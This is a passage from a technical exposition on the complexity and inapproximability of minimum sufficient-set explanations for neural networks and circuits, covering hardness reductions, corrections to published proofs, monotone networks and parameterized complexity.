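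The separate copies let the circuit test a list of candidates using only a "for all" quantifier. With one shared copy, different values of b could make different assignments true, so the circuit might accept even though no single assignment works for every b.

With a million positions and codes of the same length, the minimum is still at most 400 in the first case but more than 500,000 in the second. The list must then hold up to 10,000 assignments, which is still manageable.

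The instance of Shortest Implicant Core has a variable for each position, which is 1 when the position is in W, and X consists of all these variables set to 1. Adding positions to W never makes the circuit reject it, so the worst completion sets every free position to 0. A part of X is therefore an implicant exactly when the circuit accepts the corresponding set for all values of the copies. A standard conversion turns the circuit into a DNF formula whose terms have a constant number of literals. It adds a variable for each gate and makes the formula true if any gate variable has the wrong value or the circuit's output is 1.

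The circuit and the extra variables make the instance much larger than the number of positions, which weakens the gap relative to the instance's size. Umans corrects for this by composing the circuit with itself, using a separate copy to supply each input bit of an outer copy. A minimum of at most k then becomes at most k², and a minimum of at least m becomes at least m². The table shows the effect for r positions, assuming a single circuit has size r³ and a gap of r^0.9.

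| Levels of composition | Size of instance | Gap | Gap as a power of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r³ | r^0.9 | 0.30 |
| 2 | r⁴ | r^1.8 | 0.45 |
| 10 | r^12 | r^9 | 0.75 |
| 100 | r^102 | r^90 | 0.88 |

Better dispersers bring the 0.9 closer to 1, and more levels make the overhead relatively small. The number of levels is constant for any chosen ε, so the instance stays polynomial in size. *Hardness of approximation for quantum problems* (2012) applies the same combination of dispersers and composition to quantum analogues of these problems. The method was attractive because it does not require a quantum version of the PCP theorem. The PCP theorem is the usual starting point for inapproximability proofs, but whether a quantum version existed was an open question.

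### From formulas to networks

Bassan, Eliav and Gur use Umans' result to prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate minimum worst-case sufficient sets of ReLU networks within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) for every ε > 0, where n is the number of features.

The exponent falls from 1 to ½ because the reduction copies variables. To keep variables outside the given implicant C from making the explanation smaller, Bassan and colleagues reuse the exact construction of Barceló and colleagues, which joins k + 1 versions of the formula by AND, each with its own copies of the outside variables. If the formula has n variables, the network has up to n(k + 1) features, which can be about n². An algorithm that achieves a factor of N^(1/2−ε) for a network with N features would therefore achieve a factor of about n^(1−2ε) for the formula, which Umans' theorem rules out.

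However, k + 1 copies are enough only for the exact question. An approximation algorithm may return more than k features, and such a set can include outside variables from every version. Consider the formula

φ = (x1 AND … AND x1000) OR NOT y,

with C consisting of x1 to x1000, all set to 1. If y is 1, only the first term can make φ true, so no part of C smaller than 1,000 literals is an implicant. With k = 1, the reduction makes two versions, which contain y1 and y2 instead of y, and the input sets both to 0. The set {y1, y2} is then sufficient for the network. The exact reduction still correctly reports that no single feature is sufficient, but the network's minimum is 2 while the formula's is 1,000. The gap has disappeared.

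We can repair the proof by using |C| copies, where |C| is the number of literals in C. Let S be any sufficient set of the resulting network.

- If S contains outside variables from every version, it has at least |C| features, so C itself is a solution of at most the same size.
- If S contains no outside variables from some version, the features that S shares with C must make that version true by themselves, so they form an implicant.

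In both cases, S yields an implicant within C that is no larger than S. Conversely, every implicant within C makes all the versions true, so it is a sufficient set. The two minimum sizes are therefore equal, and any approximate solution for the network gives an equally good one for the formula. In the example, y has 1,000 copies, so holding all of them takes as many features as holding C. The network has |C| features from C and |C| copies of each of the n − |C| other variables, or |C|(n − |C| + 1) features in total. This is never more than n², so the theorem still holds with exponent ½ − ε.

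The result also covers real-valued features. The added units that measure how far each feature is from 0 or 1 leave the sufficient sets unchanged, so they preserve approximation factors as well as exact minima. Bassan and colleagues give the network two output scores, and the first wins ties. The second score equals the first plus the original network's output and the total deviation of the features from 0 or 1, so the first class wins only if every feature is 0 or 1 and the original network outputs 0. The same proof works when each feature can change by at most ε, provided ε is greater than 1, because the permitted range then includes both 0 and 1. Smaller ranges only require rescaling the features. For example, if the features take the values 0 and 0.01 and the first layer multiplies them by 100, a range slightly above 0.01 is enough.

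### Whether the exponent can be improved

No later publication appears to have improved on the exponent ½ for worst-case sufficient sets at this level of hardness. A weak exponent can result from a wasteful reduction, but some problems do become easier to approximate at that point. For several problems about shortening DNF formulas, reductions from Shortest Implicant Core had given an exponent of only ¼ − ε. Dick and Umans raised it to ⅓ − ε or ½ − ε, depending on the problem.

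For one of these problems, they showed that ½ is the right exponent. The task is to delete terms from a formula that depends on all its variables, leaving an equivalent formula with as few literals as possible. Their algorithm uses randomness and an NP oracle, which immediately answers NP questions. If the formula has size n and at least √n variables, the algorithm returns it unchanged, since any equivalent formula must mention every variable. If there are fewer variables, it greedily adds the term with the fewest literals per newly covered satisfying assignment. The result is within a factor of the minimum size that is proportional to the logarithm of the number of satisfying assignments, and hence at most proportional to the number of variables. In both cases, the result is within a factor of order √n of the minimum.

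For sufficient sets, a direct argument avoids the loss in the exponent by combining the parities from the earlier construction with an error-correcting code. Each variable outside C becomes the parity of some of M new bits, instead of being copied. A linear code with minimum distance d determines which bits go into each parity, so the sum modulo 2 of any nonempty selection of these parities depends on at least d of the new bits.

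If fewer than d new bits are held, the free bits can then still produce every combination of values for the outside variables. The held bits could restrict these values only if some sum of parities depended on held bits alone, and every such sum depends on at least d bits. If d is at least |C|, the argument for |C| copies applies again, so a sufficient set either holds at least |C| new bits, and is therefore at least as large as C, or contains an implicant within C.

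The code needs far fewer features than copying. With 100 literals in C and 100 variables outside it, copying produces 100 · 101 = 10,100 features. A code with 500 bits and minimum distance 100 exists for 100 variables, so using it takes only 600 features. In general, coding theory provides explicit codes that meet these requirements with length proportional to n. The number of features is then at most a constant times n, so the exponent in Umans' theorem stays the same. Minimum worst-case sufficient sets are therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε), although this is derived from Umans' theorem and is not a published result about networks.

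The same codes strengthen the first parity construction. If a formula is not always true, a sufficient set must contain at least one block when the blocks are separate, which is about 1/n of the features, but with a code it must contain a fixed fraction of all the features, however large the formula is. As a result, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum size of a worst-case sufficient set even within a factor of N / log N.

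### What a good approximation would imply

The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes whose questions alternate more and more times between "there is" and "for all". NP and coNP form its first level. The second level contains Σ₂ᵖ and its counterpart Π₂ᵖ. Questions in Π₂ᵖ have the form "for all … is there …".

If a polynomial-time algorithm with a perfect verifier could approximate minimum worst-case sufficient sets within a factor of n^(1/2−ε), it could solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem by distinguishing the gap instances. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would then be in P^NP. So would the complement of every such problem, because a P^NP algorithm can reverse its answer. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would therefore be the same class. By a standard theorem, all higher levels would then equal Σ₂ᵖ, so the whole hierarchy would collapse to P^NP.

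Most complexity theorists expect that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P, whereas no one has shown that P ≠ NP prevents a collapse at a higher level. The parity construction requires only P ≠ NP, but it does not rule out algorithms with a perfect verifier. Ruling those out requires the stronger assumption, and even then the argument covers only algorithms that make polynomially many calls to the verifier. With exponentially many calls, an algorithm can find the exact minimum by testing every set in order of size.

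## Hardness that remains when checking a set is easy

In general networks, it is hard to check whether a set is worst-case sufficient and hard to find a minimum one. Checking takes only one run of the network for baseline-sufficient sets, and also for worst-case sufficient sets in monotone networks, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature rises from 0 to 1. Finding a minimum set is still NP-hard in both cases, but the best possible approximation factor depends heavily on the network's structure.

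### The published proof for baseline-sufficient sets

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* by Bassan and colleagues states that it is NP-hard to approximate minimum baseline-sufficient sets of ReLU networks within a factor of n^(1−ε), for every ε > 0. The statement is correct, but its proof in the paper does not establish it.

The proof starts from the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph that are all adjacent to one another. Approximating the size of that set within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, a well-known result that goes back to Johan Håstad. The network has one feature per vertex and computes

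f = AND, over all non-adjacent pairs u and v, of (NOT x_u OR NOT x_v).

The input is all zeros, where f is 1, and the baseline is all ones. Holding the features in S fixed therefore changes every other feature to 1. The decision stays the same exactly when the vertices of those other features are all adjacent to one another, so S is baseline-sufficient exactly when the vertices outside S form a clique.

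The reduction is sound up to this point, and it gives another proof that the exact problem is NP-hard. However, a minimum sufficient set consists of the vertices left after removing a maximum clique, so a large ratio between clique sizes can become a ratio close to 1 between set sizes. Suppose a graph has 10,000 vertices and its largest clique has either 1,000 vertices or 10. The minimum sufficient set then has either 9,000 features or 9,990, so the ratio falls from 100 to 1.11.

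A simple algorithm comes within a factor of 2 of the minimum on all of these networks. It starts with no features held, and as long as two free features belong to non-adjacent vertices, it holds both. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each such pair, and the pairs do not overlap, so the result is at most twice the minimum. This is the standard 2-approximation for vertex cover, because S is a vertex cover of the complement graph. The algorithm can find the pairs by running the network with only x_u and x_v at 1 and checking whether the decision flips. These instances therefore cannot rule out approximation within any factor of 2 or more, unless P = NP. The paper's appendix restates the theorem with the smaller factor n^(1/2−ε), which is also far above 2 for large n.

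### A proof by padding

A small change to another proof in the same paper is enough to establish the claim. To show that the exact baseline problem is NP-complete, Bassan and colleagues take a formula φ and explain the function φ OR (x1 AND … AND xn) at the all-ones input, with all zeros as the baseline. The AND uses the same variables as φ, so the minimum is n if φ is unsatisfiable and at most n − 1 otherwise. We can widen this gap by giving the AND its own variables, much as Wäldchen and colleagues did with their padding for δ-sufficient sets:

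f = Φ(u₁, …, u_d) OR (v₁ AND … AND v_M).

We first evaluate Φ with all its variables at 0. If it is true, we already know that Φ is satisfiable. If not, there are two cases:

- If Φ is satisfiable, we hold the variables that some satisfying assignment sets to 1. All others drop to 0, so Φ receives exactly that assignment. This takes at most d features.
- If Φ is unsatisfiable, only the AND can keep the output at 1, and it does so only if we hold all M of its features.

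There are n = d + M features. Choosing M = (2d)^(1/ε), rounded up, makes the gap M/d larger than n^(1−ε). For a formula with ten variables and ε = ½, this gives M = 400 and n = 410. An algorithm with an approximation factor of √410, about 20.2, would return at most 202 features if the formula is satisfiable and at least 400 if it is not. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of n^(1−ε) for baseline-sufficient sets unless P = NP.

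The construction is simpler than the one for δ-sufficient sets. The baseline sets every free bit to exactly 0, so each variable needs one bit instead of a block. For a ten-variable formula, the padding needed to rule out an approximation factor of n^0.9 falls from about 2.8 × 10^18 bits to about 10^13. Real-valued features need no extra units, because the check runs the network only on mixtures of two binary inputs.

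### Monotone networks at the all-ones input

Because the formula Φ may contain negations, holding one more feature fixed can make a sufficient set insufficient, as it can for δ-sufficient sets. Monotone networks avoid this problem. An example is a credit model in which meeting an additional criterion never turns an approval into a refusal.

Let f be monotone, with output 1 at the all-ones input, and let S be any set of features. Setting every feature outside S to 0 gives the lowest output of any completion of S, since every other completion only raises some of those features to 1. S is therefore worst-case sufficient exactly when f outputs 1 with the features in S at 1 and all others at 0. This is also the condition for S to be baseline-sufficient for the all-zeros baseline. Each sufficient set corresponds to one input that f accepts, and a minimum sufficient set corresponds to an accepted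 input with as few ones as possible.

Other inputs need only small adjustments. If f(x) = 1 and some features of x are 0, holding those features doesn't help, because 0 is already their worst value. If f(x) = 0, the worst completion sets every free feature to 1, and the same argument applies after swapping 0 with 1 and AND with OR.

In complexity theory, the resulting problem is called minimum monotone satisfying assignment. The task is to satisfy a circuit that has only AND and OR gates by setting as few variables to 1 as possible. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023) point out in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* that setting every variable to 1 always works, so the trivial factor of n from returning all features applies here too. Converting a circuit into a ReLU network preserves its sufficient sets, so hardness results for these circuits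 apply to monotone networks. Approximation algorithms for circuits use the gates, so they apply to a network only if we know a circuit for it.

The approximation factor depends on the circuit's depth, the number of alternating layers of AND and OR. We can assume the output gate is an AND, because if it is an OR, we can solve the problem for each of its inputs separately and take the smallest answer. At depth one, the circuit is a single AND, and the only minimum set consists of all its features.

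### An AND of ORs

At depth two, the circuit is an AND of ORs. Each OR takes a group of features as input, and the output stays at 1 exactly when we hold at least one feature from every group. A minimum sufficient set is therefore a minimum hitting set for the groups. This problem is equivalent to set cover, where each feature is a set that covers the groups containing it.

The following network has seven features and six groups:

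f = (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x4) AND (x2 OR x5) AND (x3 OR x6) AND (x4 OR x7).

A network with one hidden layer can compute f. For each group we use a hidden unit such as relu(1 − x1 − x2), which outputs 1 when both features are 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. The output unit computes relu(1 − h), where h is the sum of the six hidden units. At the all-ones input every hidden unit is 0, so f is 1.

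| Features held, others at 0 | Hidden units that output 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | 0 | 1 |
| {1,5,6,7} | 0 | 1 |

No two of the last three groups share a feature, so every sufficient set has at least three features. Of the 35 sets of size three, only {2,3,4} is sufficient, so it is the minimum set.

The greedy algorithm for hitting set repeatedly adds the feature that belongs to the most groups not yet hit. Here it starts with feature 1, which belongs to three groups, while every other feature belongs to at most two. No two of the three remaining groups share a feature, so it adds one feature for each and ends with four instead of three.

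If there are m groups and the minimum set has k features, the greedy algorithm returns at most k ln m + 1 features. At any stage, the k features in the minimum set hit all the remaining groups, so one of them hits at least a fraction 1/k of those groups, and the greedy choice hits at least as many. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)^t groups remain, which is less than 1 once t reaches k ln m. With a million groups and a minimum of 10 features, the algorithm returns at most 139.

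Removing features one at a time has no comparable guarantee, even at depth two. *Unifying Formal Explanations* by Bassan and colleagues gives the example x1 OR (x2 AND x3), which equals (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3). If deletion starts with feature 1, it ends at {2,3}, whereas the greedy algorithm picks feature 1 first and stops.

Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within (1 − α) ln N for any α > 0, where N is the size of the instance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the greedy factor by a constant proportion unless P = NP. Uriel Feige had excluded the same factors in 1998 under the stronger assumption that some problem in NP has no algorithm running in time N^(O(log log N)).

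Both proofs start from games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players and accepts if their answers fit together. For certain games, it is NP-hard to tell whether the players can always win or can win only with some smaller probability. The set cover proof needs that smaller probability to be very low. Playing k rounds at once lowers it but raises the size of the game to the k-th power. Feige needed about log log N rounds, which made his instances slightly larger than polynomial. Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz later constructed games with a low winning probability from the start, but no one knew whether repetition would lower it further. Dinur and Steurer showed that it does in the type of game the proof uses. If the winning probability is at most ρ, playing k rounds at once reduces it to at most (4ρ)^(k/4), so a constant number of rounds is enough.

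Somewhat better factors are possible in exponential time. Dinur and Steurer conclude that reaching (1 − α) ln N takes time 2^(N^Θ(α)), unless every problem in NP can be solved in time 2^(N^o(1)). A logarithmic factor is still a far better guarantee than any available for networks in general.

### Depth three

At depth three, the inputs of each OR are ANDs, so every group requires one complete bundle of features instead of a single feature. Chlamtáč and colleagues describe an equivalent problem, Red-Blue Set Cover, in which we choose sets that cover all the blue elements and as few red elements as possible. The groups correspond to the blue elements, the bundles to the sets, and the features to the red elements.

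Approximation within a logarithmic factor is no longer possible here unless P = NP. *On the hardness of approximating label cover* (Dinur and Safra, 1999) gives the argument, which starts from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). For this argument, a PCP is a list of tests on v variables, where each test reads D variables. Either some assignment passes every test, or no assignment passes more than a small fraction s of them, and it is NP-hard to tell which.

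The circuit has one feature for every pair of a variable and a value, such as "variable 5 has value 2". Each test becomes an OR over the combinations of values that pass it, and each combination is an AND of D features. If some assignment passes every test, we can hold one feature per variable, for a total of v features.

Now suppose that no assignment passes more than a fraction s of the tests, and that a sufficient set holds ℓ values for each variable. For every test, the held features must include a complete passing combination. If we pick one of the ℓ held values at random for each variable, we pass each test with probability at least 1/ℓ^D. Some assignment therefore passes at least a fraction 1/ℓ^D of the tests, so ℓ must be at least (1/s)^(1/D). If the set holds more values for some variables than for others, the bound is weaker by a factor of about D.

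A large gap therefore depends on both a small s and few variables per test. Repeating the tests of a basic PCP achieves s = 1/n, where n is the size of the original problem, but each test then reads about log n bits. Since n^(1/log₂ n) is 2, the gap is at most a constant. *Polynomially Low Error PCPs with polyloglog n Queries via Modular Composition* (Dinur, Harsha and Kindler, 2015) reduced D to a power of log log n while keeping s polynomially small. It also filled a hole in the literature left by Dinur and Safra, who had misquoted an earlier PCP theorem as covering a growing number of queries.

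In *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) combine the new PCP with Dinur and Safra's reduction to show that depth three is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of |C|^(1/(log log |C|)^O(1)), where |C| is the number of wires in the circuit. This factor eventually exceeds every power of log |C| but stays below every fixed power of |C|. They use the result to show that even a single ReLU unit is hard to train approximately.

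For circuits of realistic size, the theorem may exclude very little. If |C| = 2^64, then log |C| is 64 and log log |C| is 6. The factor would be about 1,600 if the unspecified exponent O(1) were 1, but only 1.23 if it were 3. The theorem separates depth three from depth two for large enough circuits, but it doesn't specify how large they must be.

### Algorithms and lower bounds at greater depth

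The best known algorithms at depth three and beyond have polynomial factors. Chlamtáč and colleagues achieve a factor of about m^(1/3) at depth three, where m is the number of bundles, and about N^(1/3) at depth four, where N now counts all gates and variables. For every depth t ≥ 4 their factor is about N^(1−δ), with

δ = ⅓ · 2^(3−⌈t/2⌉).

All these factors omit powers of logarithms. The exponent is ⅔ at depths five and six and ⅚ at depths seven and eight, and it approaches 1 as depth grows. Such a guarantee is useless if the circuit is much larger than its input. With 1,000 features and a million gates, N^(1/3) is about 100, but N^(2/3) is about 10,000, which is a weaker guarantee than returning every feature provides.

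Polynomial factors may be unavoidable at depth three. Chlamtáč and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor much below m^(1/4) if the Hypergraph Dense-vs-Random Conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that efficient algorithms cannot detect a small, unusually dense part hidden in a random hypergraph. It implies that one cannot closely approximate Min k-Union, the problem of choosing k sets with the smallest possible union. They reduce this problem to Red-Blue Set Cover by making all its elements red and adding to each set about log k blue elements, chosen at random from k. Covering all the blue elements then takes k sets, up to logarithmic factors, and the choice that covers the fewest red elements is one where the sets' red elements overlap heavily.

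For circuits of unlimited depth, a result of Moses Charikar and others rules out approximation within a factor of n^(1/2−ε), where n is the number of variables, under a variant of the same conjecture. These conjectures are much less secure than P ≠ NP, so the conditional bounds are better read as evidence about the limits of current algorithms.

| Circuit | Best factor in polynomial time | Excluded if P ≠ NP | Excluded under Dense-vs-Random conjectures |
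|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | – | – |
| AND of ORs | about ln m, for m groups | (1 − α) ln N | – |
| Depth three | about m^(1/3), for m bundles | \|C\|^(1/(log log \|C\|)^O(1)) | about m^(1/4−ε) |
| Depth four | about N^(1/3) | as at depth three | as at depth three |
| Depths five and six | about N^(2/3) | as at depth three | as at depth three |
| Unlimited depth | n (trivial) | as at depth three | n^(1/2−ε) |

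Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* that the gap between depths two and three narrows considerably when the minimum set is small.

### Networks that are monotone only in behaviour

The circuits in the table are guaranteed to be monotone because they contain no NOT gates. A network with weights of mixed signs can also be monotone, which corresponds to a circuit that has NOT gates but still computes a monotone function. A single run still checks a set in this case, but an algorithm can no longer read useful groups or bundles from the gates.

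Approximation is harder for these networks. Guruswami and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem of Christopher Umans that achieving a factor of n^(1/5−ε) is NP-hard when the circuit must compute a monotone function but may contain NOT gates. For circuits without NOT gates, no one has proved hardness for a fixed power of n assuming only P ≠ NP.

The codes that Umans used for worst-case sufficient sets give a larger factor. As in the worst-case proof, the features are positions, and the network lists the assignments of a formula φ whose codes lie entirely in the held set. It outputs 1 if any listed assignment satisfies φ or if the list exceeds a fixed length. Holding more positions can only add assignments to the list, so the network is monotone.

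If φ is satisfiable, the code of one satisfying assignment is sufficient. If φ is unsatisfiable, the output stays at 1 only when the list is too long, which requires about half of the positions. We can increase the number of positions to any polynomial in the size of φ while keeping the codes short. With later, better dispersers, this rules out approximation within a factor of n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0, unless P = NP. This follows from the construction and is not a published theorem about explanations. Monotone behaviour alone therefore gives no better worst-case guarantee than an arbitrary network with a baseline. The logarithmic factor depends on the network being written as an AND of ORs.

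### Finding the exact minimum with a solver

Because one run checks a set, deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is in NP for every problem in this section. A perfect SAT solver would therefore find the exact minimum size by binary search over k, using about 14 calls for 10,000 features. A few more calls per feature would find the set itself.

An integer programming solver can also search for the set directly. For baseline-sufficient sets, let s_i be 1 if we hold feature i and 0 if we do not. The network then receives b_i + s_i(x_i − b_i) as its i-th input, which is linear in s_i. For each unit h = relu(t), we add a variable a that is 0 or 1 and a number B at least as large as |t| can be, with the constraints

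- h ≥ t and h ≥ 0,
- h ≤ t + B(1 − a),
- h ≤ B·a.

If a is 1, these constraints force h = t, and if a is 0, they force h = 0. One more constraint requires the original decision, and the solver minimises the sum of the s_i. A network with 784 features and 500 hidden units gives a program with 1,284 yes-or-no variables. The program for an AND of ORs is simpler, with one constraint per group requiring the sum of its s_i to be at least 1.

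The known methods for solving such programs take exponential time in the worst case, and the hardness results give no reason to expect a polynomial-time method. For worst-case sufficient sets in general networks, even the translation into an integer program fails, because the constraints would have to cover every completion. Barceló and colleagues proved that problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so a polynomial-time translation into a single integer program would make Σ₂ᵖ equal to NP. An exact method must instead alternate between proposing a set and searching for a completion that changes the network's output, and the number of rounds can be exponential.

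## Small explanation size as a parameter

A short explanation is the most useful kind, so someone may only want to know whether five features are enough. When one run of the network checks a set, we can simply try every set of that size. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and at a million runs per second the search takes:

| Size k | Sets of k features out of 784 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 80 seconds |
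| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 28 days |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 720 million years |

The running time is roughly n^k, so each extra feature multiplies it by up to several hundred. A method whose running time grew with k at a rate independent of n would be much better.

The networks from the flawed proof for baseline-sufficient sets do allow this. Their minimum sets are vertex covers, so whenever two free features together flip the decision, we must hold at least one of them. We can try each of the two in turn and continue until no such pair remains or we have held k features. This explores at most 2^k branches, which is about a million for k = 20, whereas 784 features have about 2.5 × 10^39 subsets of size 20.

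### Fixed-parameter tractability and the W classes

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) times a polynomial in the instance size, where k is the parameter and g is a computable function. g may grow very fast, but the exponent of the polynomial must not depend on k.

Parameterized complexity has its own classes of problems that probably lack such algorithms. Their definitions all start from the problem of deciding, given a circuit and a number k, whether some assignment with exactly k ones makes the circuit output 1.

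- W[P] contains the problems that translate into this question for arbitrary circuits.
- W[2] allows only circuits of constant depth in which no path from input to output passes through more than two gates with more than two inputs each.
- W[1] allows only one such large gate on each path.

The translations must run in fixed-parameter time, and the new parameter must be bounded by a function of the old one. Clique is complete for W[1] because it can be written as a large AND of small conditions, one for each non-adjacent pair of vertices. Hitting set needs a large AND of large ORs and is complete for W[2].

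FPT is contained in W[1], W[1] in W[2], and W[2] in W[P]. Most researchers believe these classes are all different. If P = NP, they all equal FPT, so assuming that they differ is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Of the three assumptions used below, FPT ≠ W[1] is the strongest and FPT ≠ W[P] the weakest. All three follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables.

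### Finding the exact minimum when it is small

Even for decision trees, finding the exact minimum explanation size is not fixed-parameter tractable when that size is the parameter, unless FPT = W[2]. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) studies how the difficulty of explaining a decision depends on parameters such as the sizes of the explanation and the model. The first part of an extended version with the same title (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) covers decision trees, rule-based models and their ensembles.

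Their proof for decision trees reduces from hitting set. Given a family of groups of features, they build a decision tree, with one path per group, that outputs 1 only when the features set to 1 are exactly the members of one group. The all-zeros input gets output 0, and fixing a set S of features keeps them at 0. If S misses some group, setting exactly that group's features to 1 changes the output to 1. If S includes a feature from every group, each group has a feature stuck at 0, so the output stays 0. The worst-case sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets.

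In the earlier seven-feature example, with groups {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} and {4,7}, the tree outputs 1 on only six inputs. Holding features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 rules out all six, so the minimum explanation is again {2,3,4}.

For a single tree, we can try all sets of size k, because checking each one takes polynomial time. This method does not carry over to other models that look transparent. Ordyniak and colleagues show that for decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, the problem is coNP-hard even at k = 0. This is because the empty set is sufficient exactly when the model gives every input the same class, and a decision set can represent any DNF formula. The same holds for majority votes of decision trees, even if each tree has constant size.

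These theorems concern exact minima, so they do not exclude approximation.

### Measuring the approximation against k

For small explanations, an approximation factor such as √n can be too loose. With 784 features, it allows an explanation of 140 features when five are enough. Marx (2013), in *Completely inapproximable monotone and antimonotone parameterized problems*, uses a ratio ρ(k) that depends only on the size of the solution. If a solution of size at most k exists, an fpt approximation algorithm returns one of size at most k · ρ(k), in time g(k) times a polynomial in the input size. With ρ(k) = 2^k and k = 5, the limit is 160 features, regardless of the network's size.

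His hardness results exclude even a weaker kind of algorithm, called fpt cost approximation, which only answers yes or no. Given an instance and a number K, it must

- reject if the minimum is larger than K;
- accept if K is at least opt · ρ(opt), where opt is the minimum.

It may give either answer in between. Any fpt approximation algorithm for a problem whose solutions are easy to check gives such a procedure, since we can check the solution it returns and look at its size.

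If one run is enough to check a set, the extra running time g(k) can be removed. Marx sketches how to convert an fpt approximation algorithm into a polynomial-time one whose ratio may be different but still depends only on the minimum. We run the algorithm for every target size from 1 to n, stop each run after a fixed polynomial number of steps, and keep the best valid set. If the instance is large compared with g(opt), the run with the correct target finishes in time. Otherwise, only finitely many instances are possible for each value of opt, so the worst ratio among them depends only on opt.

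The padding proof for baseline-sufficient sets translates a formula with d variables into a network whose minimum is at most d if the formula is satisfiable and M otherwise. To rule out a guarantee of k³ features, M only has to exceed d³, which is 1,000,000 for 100 variables. To rule out k · 2^k, M has to exceed d · 2^d, which is about 1.3 × 10^32 for the same number of variables. The network is then exponentially large, so the proof does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms with that guarantee. Ruling out every ratio ρ(k) requires hard instances whose minimum remains small as the network grows.

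### General networks

For worst-case sufficient sets in general networks, the parity-block instances already have this property. Their smallest sufficient set has size 1 if the formula ψ is always true and size more than m otherwise, where m is the block length.

Suppose there were an fpt cost approximation algorithm with some ratio ρ, and let R be ρ(1), rounded up. We build the network with blocks of length R and run the algorithm with K = R.

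- If ψ is always true, the minimum is 1. Since R is at least 1 · ρ(1), the algorithm must accept.
- If ψ is not always true, the minimum is at least R + 1, so the algorithm must reject.

The number R does not depend on ψ, so g(R) is a constant and the procedure takes polynomial time. It decides a coNP-complete problem, so P = NP. If ρ(1) were 2,000, for example, we would use blocks of 2,000 bits, and the algorithm would have to distinguish a minimum of 1 from a minimum of at least 2,001.

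The same argument covers any explainer that always returns a sufficient set, because the size of the set determines the answer. It does not cover an algorithm that may return anything when no small sufficient set exists. On the instances used in the argument, such an algorithm could always return {w}, the single feature that is sufficient when ψ is always true. It would be correct whenever a small sufficient set existed, but nobody could efficiently tell when {w} was not sufficient. A size guarantee is therefore useful here only with a guarantee of sufficiency.

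### Baseline-sufficient and δ-sufficient sets

When one run checks a set, every instance with k = 1 is easy, because there are only n candidates. The hard instances must let k grow, though more slowly than the network. For baseline-sufficient sets, a short padding argument produces them. Let C be a circuit for which we want to know whether some assignment with exactly k ones makes its output 1, and define

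f = [C(s₁, …, s_n) AND exactly k of the s_i are 1] OR (v₁ AND … AND v_M).

We explain f at the all-ones input with the all-zeros baseline. If the assignment exists, holding its k ones is enough. Otherwise, the only minimum set consists of all M padding features, and choosing M just above k · ρ(k) makes this set too large for the algorithm to accept. For k = 5 and ρ(k) = 2^k, 161 padding features are enough. Baseline-sufficient sets therefore have no fpt cost approximation with any ratio unless FPT = W[P].

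This proof depends on the network rejecting sets of the wrong size. As Marx remarks about similar results, if the acceptable solutions can all have the same size, then any approximation algorithm has to find an optimal one. He considers inapproximability more meaningful for problems where adding elements to a solution always gives another solution.

The construction of Wäldchen and colleagues for δ-sufficient sets does not settle the case of small k. It represents each true variable by a block of ⌈log₂(d/(1−δ))⌉ features. With 300 variables and δ = 0.9, a satisfying assignment with only five ones takes 60 features, and this number grows with the number of variables. A parameterized reduction would need to bound the explanation size by a function of the number of ones alone.

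### Monotone networks

In a monotone network, holding more features never hurts, so the previous trick fails. Marx proved that minimum monotone satisfying assignment, which he calls monotone circuit satisfiability, has no fpt cost approximation with any ratio unless FPT = W[P]. Before Marx's proof, Michael Alekhnovich and Alexander Razborov had excluded a ratio of 2, under a slightly stronger assumption, while studying how hard it is to find logical proofs. Kord Eickmeyer and others then excluded every polylogarithmic ratio and conjectured the result Marx later proved.

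The proof takes a monotone circuit C and a number k, and builds a circuit C′ whose minimum is at most k if C can be satisfied with k ones, and more than k′ = ⌈k · ρ(k)⌉ otherwise. It uses a family of colourings of the features with k′ colours. For each colouring, C′ tests whether there are k colours such that C is still satisfied after every held feature of any other colour is switched off. C′ outputs 1 only if every colouring in the family passes this test.

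- If k features satisfy C, they have at most k colours in any colouring. Choosing those colours keeps all of them, so the same k features satisfy C′.
- Suppose k′ features satisfy C′. The family contains a colouring that gives them k′ different colours. Any k colours then keep at most k of these features, so k or fewer features satisfy C.

The seven-feature example shows how this removes larger solutions. Its minimum is three, so it has no solution with k = 2, but {1,5,6,7} satisfies it with four features. If a colouring gives these four features different colours, any two colours keep only two of them, which is too few, so {1,5,6,7} does not satisfy C′ when k′ = 4. The all-ones input may also fail to satisfy C′, in which case the answer is no, and a single evaluation is enough to check this.

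A family with the required property is called a k′-perfect family of hash functions. An explicit construction has 2^(O(k′)) · log n members, so the new circuit is larger by a factor that depends on k and grows only logarithmically with n.

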